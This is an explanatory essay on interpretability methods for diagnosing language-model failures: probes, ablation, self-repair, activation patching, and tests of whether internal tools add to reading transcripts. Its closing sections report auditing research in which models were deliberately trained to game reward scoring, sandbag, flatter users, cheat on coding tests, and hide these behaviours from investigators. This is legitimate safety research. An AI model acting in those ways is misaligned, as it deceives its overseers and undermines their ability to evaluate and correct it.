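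The first tests overstated how often the fix works, because the researchers tried many layers and chose the best one using the same failures they measured it on. Applied at the best layer, the fix corrected six of eight failures in Qwen2.5-32B, and a similar small test on Gemma suggested a rate of about 69%. The researchers then took all the failures on common-word lists of 11, 13 or 15 items, a little over 100 for each model, and repeatedly split them in half, choosing the best layer on one half and measuring it on the other. With this method, the fix worked on 20% of failures in Qwen2.5-32B, 25% in Qwen2.5-14B and 5.5% in Gemma.

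Even in Qwen, the fix spoiled more answers than it corrected. In the 32B model, it corrected 84 wrong answers and spoiled 182 right ones. If both figures cover all 1,300 prompts, as they seem to, it corrected about a fifth of the wrong answers and spoiled about a fifth of the right ones. An intervention that only disrupted the model's choice between neighbouring numbers could produce a similar result.

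Adding the average difference between activations for the right and wrong counts changed all three models' answers. It fixed up to 28% of Gemma's failures, but Gemma's accuracy on a sample of lists it had counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%. So Gemma's answer can be changed by editing its activations, but not by reversing a late MLP.

The researchers also tried to predict where the reversal would work, but they were wrong about Mistral-Small-24B. In their first models, the reversal had seemed to help most when the wrong answers were concentrated on a few numbers. Mistral-Small-24B also prefers even numbers, but its wrong answers are more spread out, so they predicted that the reversal would do almost nothing. Instead, it corrected 28% of the failures, more than in either Qwen model.

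### What is established for which models

The best-established result is that models differ in how they miscount. On identical lists, the seven larger models make systematically different mistakes, and at least three of them count almost perfectly when they enumerate the items first. No single explanation, whether tokens or one faulty layer, fits all seven.

The claim that a model represents the right count without expressing it is best supported for three of Dai and Fan's six models, on mixed rows where count and length vary separately. For the models studied by Venkatesh and by Ait Hou and colleagues, the probes show that the activations retain something closely tied to the count, but this could be the length of the prompt or, for letters, the spelling of the word. The claim that a late MLP distorts an otherwise usable count has good support only in Llama-3.2-3B, for one wording of one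 kind of list.

None of this explains why Claude Fable 5 loses count after about 317 items. Its activations aren't public, and the open-weight models that Dai and Fan examined no longer held an exact count past their own limits. Claude's failure may have a quite different cause from whatever makes a small Llama model count 14 apples in a list of ten.

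## When does a test on a model's internals give a misleading explanation?

Some of the doubts about the counting studies apply to studies of any failure. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and removing a component that matters can have little effect. Researchers understand these problems well and can check for most of them with little work compared with the original experiment.

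### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can learn a task by itself, with little help from the model it is supposed to measure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog", for example, had the same meaningless label in every sentence. Grammar can't predict such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and measure

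selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe built as a small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network does almost as well on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

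The control has to match the suspected shortcut. Assigning random labels to words wouldn't expose a probe that relies on the length of the prompt, as the counting probes may do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control for probes that rely on position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for activations from early positions. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so a probe that relies only on position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels.

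Random labels aren't a perfect control either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the activations can't contain the answer to a random task. If an activation identifies the word, it contains everything needed to look up the word's label.

To test whether the model uses what a selective probe reads, researchers try to erase the information and see whether the model can still do its task. A common way is to remove the probe's direction w (scaled to length one) from the activation:

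h′ = h − (h · w)w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing the direction a probe has found usually erases none of the information the probe was reading. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity). After removing the direction, he trained a new probe on what remained. In one network, the first probe was right 98.7% of the time and the new one 98.8%.

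Jiang explains this with a two-number activation that stores the same fact y twice, h = (y, y). The probe happens to read the first copy, and removing that copy leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy collapses if it also reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The fact is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

The remedy is to keep removing directions and training new probes until no linear probe beats chance. Elazar and colleagues combined this kind of erasure with a test of the model's behaviour in 2021 and called the method amnesic probing. Jiang also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. On parity and a similar task with permutations, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions repeatedly eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations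 of network and task, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4%. The single-direction test had failed to show that these networks needed the information.

One training run in the tenth combination shows the opposite. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe identified the parity only 51.4% of the time (chance is 50%), but the network performed as well as before. The network therefore didn't need the parity information that a probe had been able to read at that layer.

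Erasure is also less informative when it removes most of a layer. Each layer of these networks has only 128 numbers, and on a task about nested brackets, removing 100 random directions lowered a transformer's accuracy above chance by 59%. The comparison is much clearer with 32 directions, where the loss was 83% for the probe's directions and 4% for random ones. Linear erasure may also leave information that a nonlinear probe could read.

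### Causes with a backup

Suppose the logit of a wrong answer is the larger of two signals,

y = max(a, b)

and both signals equal 4. As with the review that contains both "9/10" and "masterpiece", removing either one changes nothing, and only removing both lowers y to 0. If a is 4 and b is 3, ablating a lowers y by only 1, and ablating b still does nothing.

Testing attention heads in pairs would solve this, but GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs, and a signal can have more than one backup. Researchers therefore need some indication of which heads to test together.

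In real models, the backup may even grow stronger when the original disappears. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They measured how much each layer's attention output and MLP output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced each output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less than the direct contribution, although we would expect it to fall by at least that much because later layers also lose something they may depend on.

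The effect was missing because later layers compensated for the ablation. When the researchers replaced the attention output of layer 18 on one prompt, attention in layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than it normally does. Late MLPs, which usually lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two reactions together made up about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer that adds 2 to the answer's logit appears to add only 0.6.

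Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. According to Garg and Beck's *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several families of models and traced part of it to the rescaling of the residual stream. Rescaling divides the stream by its overall size. Removing a component often makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it has a larger effect after rescaling.

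An ablation with no effect can also mean that a later component normally cancels the ablated one. McGrath and colleagues compare two toy models in which a value x affects the output both directly and through a later component. In the first, the later component always subtracts x, so x has no net effect on the output. In the second, the later component does nothing unless x is ablated, and then it supplies x's usual value. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both models, even though x normally produces all of the output in the second.

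A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing what the later components contribute before and after the ablation, or by holding them at their normal values while removing the first component, so that they can't compensate for its removal. A component with a large direct contribution but a small ablation effect may well have a backup. The researcher can then remove it together with the later components that changed most.

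### Effects that the intervention creates

Researchers often want to patch less than a whole component, so they look for a single direction that carries one piece of information and copy only the part of the activation along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can change the output as expected through a pathway the model wasn't using.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

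y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit can't affect the output. The second could, but it is 0 for every input. Only the third passes the input on to the output. Now we patch the run with input 5, which has hidden state (5, 0, 5), into the run with input 1, which has (1, 0, 1), along the direction halfway between the first two units. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

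The patch makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5, without changing the unit that carries the input. It uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second unit, which stays inactive on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. But patching the whole MLP raised the difference by 8%, so the layer as a whole wasn't passing on this information. They then removed the disconnected part of the direction, which can't affect the MLP's output. If the rest carried the signal, this shouldn't have mattered, but the effect shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, lowering the difference by 140.7% with its disconnected part and 127.5%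 without it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They argue that real activations vary in directions that later parts of the model ignore, so the test can reject a good explanation. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, the one that carries the signal. After they remove the disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

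That number depends on the length of the remaining direction, which Wu and colleagues leave shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the usual formula for patching a direction requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the misleading direction. The network has only one output number, so only one direction in its hidden state can affect that output, and every direction put through the test is reduced to that one. We therefore can't use the toy network to tell whether the test works. An MLP in GPT-2 small writes 768 numbers, so different directions can remain different after being put through the test.

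Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same behavior, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. Both points seem fair to me, but the result for the whole MLP matters more for explaining a failure, because a pathway that was inactive when the model failed can't have caused the failure, however strongly it responds to a patch.

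*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. Patching a learned direction often has a larger measured effect than patching the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole activation changes the logit difference by 2 and patching one direction changes it by 6, patching everything else must change it by about −4. The direction's larger effect therefore doesn't show that it isolates the concept especially well.

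Much of the excess comes from how researchers train the direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, training that rewarded ever larger effects produced a direction just before the output that moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the excess mostly disappeared, across fourteen models. Even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole residual stream at the same place (123.6%), so training may have inflated that effect too.

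A second check is to compare the patched activation with those the network produces without a patch. In the copying network, the second unit is 0 on every input but 2 after the patch, which a researcher would notice by first recording the unit's normal range. The same check is useful for zero ablation and added noise.

### Several explanations that all fit

More than one explanation may pass every test, even when the tests use natural activations and the model has no backups. For example, a network could compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs but use different intermediate steps.

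In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. Many of these circuits computed XOR without error on their own, and there were often several ways to interpret what a single circuit's neurons computed. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, each in several places, meaning that changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

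Testing an explanation on only four inputs can rule out few alternatives. A language model accepts vastly more inputs, so more explanations can be ruled out, but it also contains far more circuits, and nobody can list them all. A researcher who finds one circuit that reproduces a failure usually doesn't know how many others would also reproduce it.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict the model's behaviour or let someone control it. That may be enough for a developer if the competing explanations lead to the same repair. If they don't, the developer needs an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. If no such experiment is available, it is safer to claim only what the explanations have in common. For example, if every circuit that reproduces an error includes a certain head, the evidence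 for that head is stronger than the evidence for any one circuit.

### A circuit that holds for only some inputs

A model may also use different components for inputs that look like the same task to us. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B with numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun estimated how much removing each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections would change performance, ranked the connections by importance, and then compared the rankings across combinations.

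The combinations fell into about five families when the threshold for "the same circuit" was a rank correlation of 0.6. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer. Reversing a pair of lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. An explanation of errors on sums like 48,213 + 7 may therefore not apply to 7 + 48,213.

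The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, so all the sums have a good deal in common, and most of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. The importance estimates are also noisy, so two rankings might differ even for the same kind of sum. A good check is to split inputs of one kind in half at random and correlate the rankings from the two halves. Only a correlation between different kinds of sum that is clearly lower than this suggests a different circuit. Even then, as Sun points out, different components may carry out the same procedure.

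Sun's other main example is closer to debugging. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, had to evaluate expressions made up of "not", "True" and "False". Adding parentheses doesn't change the value of these expressions, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 40% and changed which connections inside the model were important. The model seems to use a different computation when it fails this way, so someone who had studied only expressions without parentheses couldn't have explained the failure.

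### Corrupted runs that repair themselves

Models often give the right answer even when words in a prompt are missing, replaced or misspelled, so a model may recover the missing information during the corrupted run in activation patching. Garg and Beck studied how models do this, using five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and small transformers without MLPs that they trained to continue number sequences. The small models saw no damaged sequences in training.

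Garg and Beck copied clean activations into the damaged runs. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the undamaged positions had more effect. Near the end, almost all of the effect came from patching the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed the same general pattern.

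This pattern also occurs when there is nothing to repair. In Nanda's example with John and Mary, the important information moved from the changed name to the final position. Garg and Beck also report that removing up to all eight heads in one layer of a small model hardly affected its ability to recover. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on particular heads in a layer, but the other layers may have compensated, as other layers did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments.

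The practical problem is that recovery distorts the usual patching score, the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted results that a patch closes. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4. On one prompt the model recovers well from the damage and still reaches 3, and on another it fails and ends at −1. A patch that adds 0.5 in both cases gets very different scores:

(3.5 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 0.5

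(−0.5 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.1

Averaging such scores gives the most weight to the prompts on which the damage had the least effect. It is better to report the change in logit difference itself, and to separate prompts on which the model recovered from those on which it failed, because the second group is the relevant one for explaining a failure. Swapping words, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, avoids much of the problem, because the corrupted prompt then has its own right answer and the model has nothing to recover.

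Garg and Beck also trained probes to predict from the first layer whether one of the larger models would fail on a damaged prompt. Averaged over the tests, a failed prompt got a higher risk score than a successful one 78% of the time. The prompts had different amounts of damage, so some of the probes' success may come from detecting how badly damaged a prompt was. For the small models, Garg and Beck ruled this out by training separate probes for each amount of damage.

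### Claims that could turn out false

All these checks work only if the explanation is specific enough to be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish needs a gendered article for "doctor", and the model outputs the masculine "el". Suppose a neuron that is active on "doctor" causes this output. One might then conclude that the model treats doctors as male.

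In Lee and colleagues' imaginary training data, however, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and the model would be biased only if it represents "doctor". No experiment on similar sentences can separate the two readings, but an input edit can, because the neuron's response to a female doctor or a male teacher would depend on which reading is right. The claim that the neuron represents doctors becomes testable once the researcher predicts that it will be active for the female doctor and inactive for the male teacher.

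Lee and colleagues say explanations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think many claims based on features from sparse autoencoders fall short, because steering with one feature changes several behaviours, or works on some prompts and fails on very similar ones. They also cite a "refusal" feature found on chat conversations that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. In their assessment, none of four common types of method, including probes and sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three standards. A particular claim made with one of these methods can still meet them if someone tests it properly.

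### Checking one claim

Suppose the review classifier labels a hundred sentences like "The food was not bad" as negative, with an average logit difference (positive minus negative) of −1. A probe can decode a negative opinion from the output of the layer-8 MLP at the word "bad". A researcher suspects that this MLP causes the failure and tests this as follows, with invented results.

1. **Say what would refute it.** Without the MLP's normal output, at least half of the hundred sentences should become positive. Sentences like "The food was bad" should stay negative.
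2. **Remove the component and a control.** The researcher replaces the MLP's output with its average over many reviews. The logit difference rises only to −0.4, and 12 labels change. Doing the same to a randomly chosen MLP changes 5. By the standard set in advance, the claim has failed.
3. **Look for a backup.** The MLP directly contributes −2 to the logit difference, but removing it gained only 0.6. The layer-9 MLP turns out to push harder towards "negative" when the layer-8 MLP is missing. With both replaced, the difference rises to 1 and 86 labels change. The researcher now has a new claim about two MLPs, which needs new sentences because these ones suggested it.
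4. **Use activations from real inputs.** On a fresh hundred sentences, the researcher copies the whole outputs of both MLPs from runs on "The food wasn't bad" and similar sentences, which the classifier gets right. This changes 83 labels, so the effect doesn't depend on an artificial average or a specially trained direction.
5. **Test a rival explanation.** Perhaps the attention heads that carry "not" to "bad" are too weak. Doubling their output fixes only 9 sentences, which counts against this version of the rival.
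6. **Change the kind of input.** The result holds for hotel reviews and for "not awful". It fails for "I thought the food would be bad, but it wasn't", where replacing both MLPs corrects only 20 of 100 errors.
7. **Count what breaks.** With both MLPs replaced, 31 of 100 sentences like "The food was bad" become positive. The two MLPs also do useful work in recognising negative words, so they aren't a separate fault that someone could simply remove.

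The evidence supports only a narrower claim than the original, that the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 push the classifier towards "negative" when "not" comes directly before a negative adjective. If the layer 8 MLP is missing, the layer 9 MLP largely takes over. It is still unclear why "not" doesn't prevent this, and the next experiment should compare "was not bad" with "wasn't bad" in the layers before layer 8.

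## Do internal readings add anything to input edits and transcripts?

An explanation based on a model's activations can pass every check in the previous section and still be useless to a developer who could have worked it out by reading the conversation. When Karvonen and colleagues applied one interpretability tool to the randomNum prompt, the tool's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". That is a good clue that the parameter names misled Gemma, but an attentive reader might have guessed that from the names in the prompt and the wrong range in Gemma's answer.

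### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

One way to test an explanation is to give it to an observer, change the input, and ask the observer to predict what the model will do. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed this test in 2023 and called it counterfactual simulatability. The explanation that parameter names misled Gemma does well on this test, because an observer who believes it will correctly predict the effect of renaming the parameters.

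The observer's score means little by itself. If an observer with an interpretability tool gets 75% of yes-or-no predictions right, the tool may be responsible for all of the 25 points above chance or for none of them, because people and language models can often guess the effect of an edit from the transcript. Researchers therefore measure uplift:

uplift = score with the tool − score without it

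The two observers must have the same information apart from the tool. Besides accuracy, Karvonen and colleagues use AUROC, the chance that an observer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the probability at which the observer switches from "no" to "yes".

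### Three tools that read activations

For their test, Karvonen and colleagues reused the prompt edits that CHIVE had already tried. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a transcript, a behaviour and a description of one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. There were 1,294 such claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, roughly half of them true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

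- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a label for each.
- An activation oracle answered questions. It is a language model that researchers have trained to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer any question about them in ordinary language.
- A natural-language autoencoder wrote a short description of the activation at each chosen token, without needing a question.

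A natural-language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few phrases of English. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those phrases and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The activation verbaliser that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview is the first half of such a pair.

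In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that this training doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Bible verse" whenever Llama processed a number like 9.11. The reconstructor could learn to turn "Bible verse" back into the right activation, and the pair would get a high reward even if the activation had nothing to do with the Bible. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recover about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, but this figure only measures how closely lists of numbers match, so it can't show whether the English is accurate.

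### No tool beat the transcript

The table shows the AUROC for the claims about Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors to check whether the result was specific to Opus.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
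| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Giving Opus more tool calls or more tokens per call made no difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools changed some of Opus's answers. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mostly made it less willing to predict an effect, whether or not there was one. With them, Opus reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims, and 82% of those reversals were towards "no effect", which is the wrong answer for a true claim. The reversals lower accuracy by 16 × (0.82 − 0.18) ≈ 10 points, which matches the fall from 73% to 63% on true claims. On false claims, the same tendency raised accuracy from 74% to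 81%. Accuracy over all the claims fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%.

The descriptions helped in one case. A user had pasted in code that a decompiler had reconstructed from a finished program, and Gemma explained one expression in it wrongly. The descriptions mentioned the same wrong idea at every token and never the decompiler, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the idea and didn't need the surrounding code. With them, Opus's probability for the correct answer rose from 0.25 to 0.72. In another case, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of one and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

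The descriptions almost never connected a cause with its effect. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the descriptions Opus had requested for any explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. It found one for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcript raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the AUROC by just 0.001, so they contained almost nothing useful that Opus hadn't already found in the transcript.

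### What the test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded interventions. The right answer to each question is the outcome of a prompt edit, so a predictor that could edit the prompt could get the answer by running the edit, and one that could patch or steer activations could come close to doing so. The results are therefore evidence about reading activations, but they don't show whether patching, ablation or steering is worth the effort. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

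The questions also limit what counts as an explanation, because they are all about how behaviour depends on the prompt. If two models misread randomNum on exactly the same prompts but for different internal reasons, every question would have the same correct answer for both, so a tool that could tell the models apart would get no credit for doing so.

Most cases in the test are simple mistakes or odd choices in a story, but developers also tend to use these tools on harder cases. Anthropic uses them in its system cards to investigate, for example, whether a model knew that it was concealing something, and often no clean edit exists that would check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues think that such sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations, but they also point out that claims about what a model believed often imply a causal claim. Evidence that a model considered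 its way around a permission check legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. They conclude that a causal claim based on these tools is only suggestive until someone tests it by intervening, and that system cards should separate what the tool revealed from what the transcript already showed. I think the second recommendation is more useful because it would take very little work to follow.

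A test by Karvonen and colleagues weakens another defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would otherwise have thought of. They took four examples from the paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models that predate the paper. In every case, the cause that the tool had uncovered was among the model's first three guesses at least six times out of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

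How much a tool adds also depends on how well the reader can judge the text without it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the activations held information that was missing from its answers about the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 judged all of this much more accurately from the text alone.

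Bazzani and Mossing also set a task closer to debugging. They showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen with a square marking the right option, then one with the square on a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description of Qwen's activation whether the square was the reason. They then built an autoencoder that drew on more layers and positions, which improved most of their other results but not this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

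### When the model can explain itself

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. They planted a hidden rule in each copy, a decision tree that uses between one and four of the facts. To control how much an investigator could learn just by asking, they trained a third of the models to give a true explanation after each answer, a third to give a false one based on irrelevant facts, and a third to give none.

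An investigator received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 used this to guess the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 more inputs.

The researchers wanted to avoid what they call the elicitation confounder. If a model would have revealed its rule when asked, then a tool that uncovers the rule may only be making up for a question that nobody put to the model. They prove a limit on the genuine gain. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

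gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If W only repeats what the explanation contained, I is zero and the tool can't help. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. Relevance patching is a refinement of gradient scores.

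| Added to the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing (attribution graphs) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

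When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave a false explanation or none, the two gradient methods gave gains of roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable gain.

Even the gradient result needs some caution, because Zhong and colleagues got about the same accuracy as plain gradients without looking inside the model. They used a program designed for decision-tree rules, which took a vote among many trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% on the three groups, so using the examples more systematically can help as much as using gradients. The gradient methods are more clearly better at identifying which facts the rule uses. For models without explanations, the overlap between the proposed facts and the true ones (F1) was 62% with the examples alone, 68% with the voting program and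 78% with relevance patching. The gain in accuracy is smaller, probably because knowing the right facts doesn't reveal the exact thresholds, such as a price limit.

To find out why the tools differed so much, the researchers used each one to score facts in the car-buying inputs and examined what the scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the model's rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, while which fact it was explained only 3%. For the logit lens, these figures were 2% and 47%. A car's colour got much the same logit-lens score whether or not the model used colour to decide. This is partly because the score was the logit of the fact's name, and some names are more common words than others. Still, the logit-lens scores contained almost no information about the rule, and the sparse-autoencoder scores did no better.

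The three tools in Karvonen and colleagues' test all describe what an activation represents. None uses gradients, although gradient-based methods were the only internal methods that helped in Pando. Gradients estimate the effect of changing the input, which is much closer to what the claims are about, so they would be the obvious thing to try next.

### Where internal tools have helped

The best results for internal tools come from auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour secretly trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such games from 2025. In Samuel Marks and colleagues' game, three of four human teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. In Jordan Taylor and colleagues' game, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

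Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by having AI agents investigate the model from the first game. Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of these behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess, either by showing them suitable answers alone or while also penalising confessions. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

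The table compares the average of five internal tools with ordinary chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Suitable answers only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Suitable answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

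One of the five tools, steering a model towards honesty, lowers these averages. With it, the agent succeeded in 22.3% of investigations, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. This was because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

In some cases, internal tools far outperformed ordinary chat. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with a tool that needs no access to the model's internals. This last tool has another language model write many opening phrases for the target's answers and collects the continuations. Across all 56 models, the best tool was a similar one in which Llama continued pieces of plain text, with a success rate of 58.0%. If Sheshadri and colleagues had compared the internal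 tools only with ordinary chat, some of those tools would have looked much more valuable than they are.

The agent's use of the tools may also be part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A better investigator might narrow it, although stronger predictors such as Opus 4.8 did not benefit from the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' test.

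### How far do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Karvonen and colleagues think the auditing games make internal tools look better than they would on ordinary failures. Training a model on one narrow behaviour often leaves a conspicuous trace in its activations. For example, when researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, a good way to find the word is to read the activations where the model's answer begins and look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural failures usually lack such a trace. "Max" and "min" misled Gemma, and both are visible in the prompt, so the difficulty is working out that they matter.

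The bias may also go the other way if the training damages the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned to give no explanation. They scored 85.7% as high as the original Gemma on general conversation, but scored only 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled Gemma's. Wang and colleagues then trained the same 80 rules into fresh copies of Gemma with DPO, a gentler method that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the new models stayed much closer to the original.

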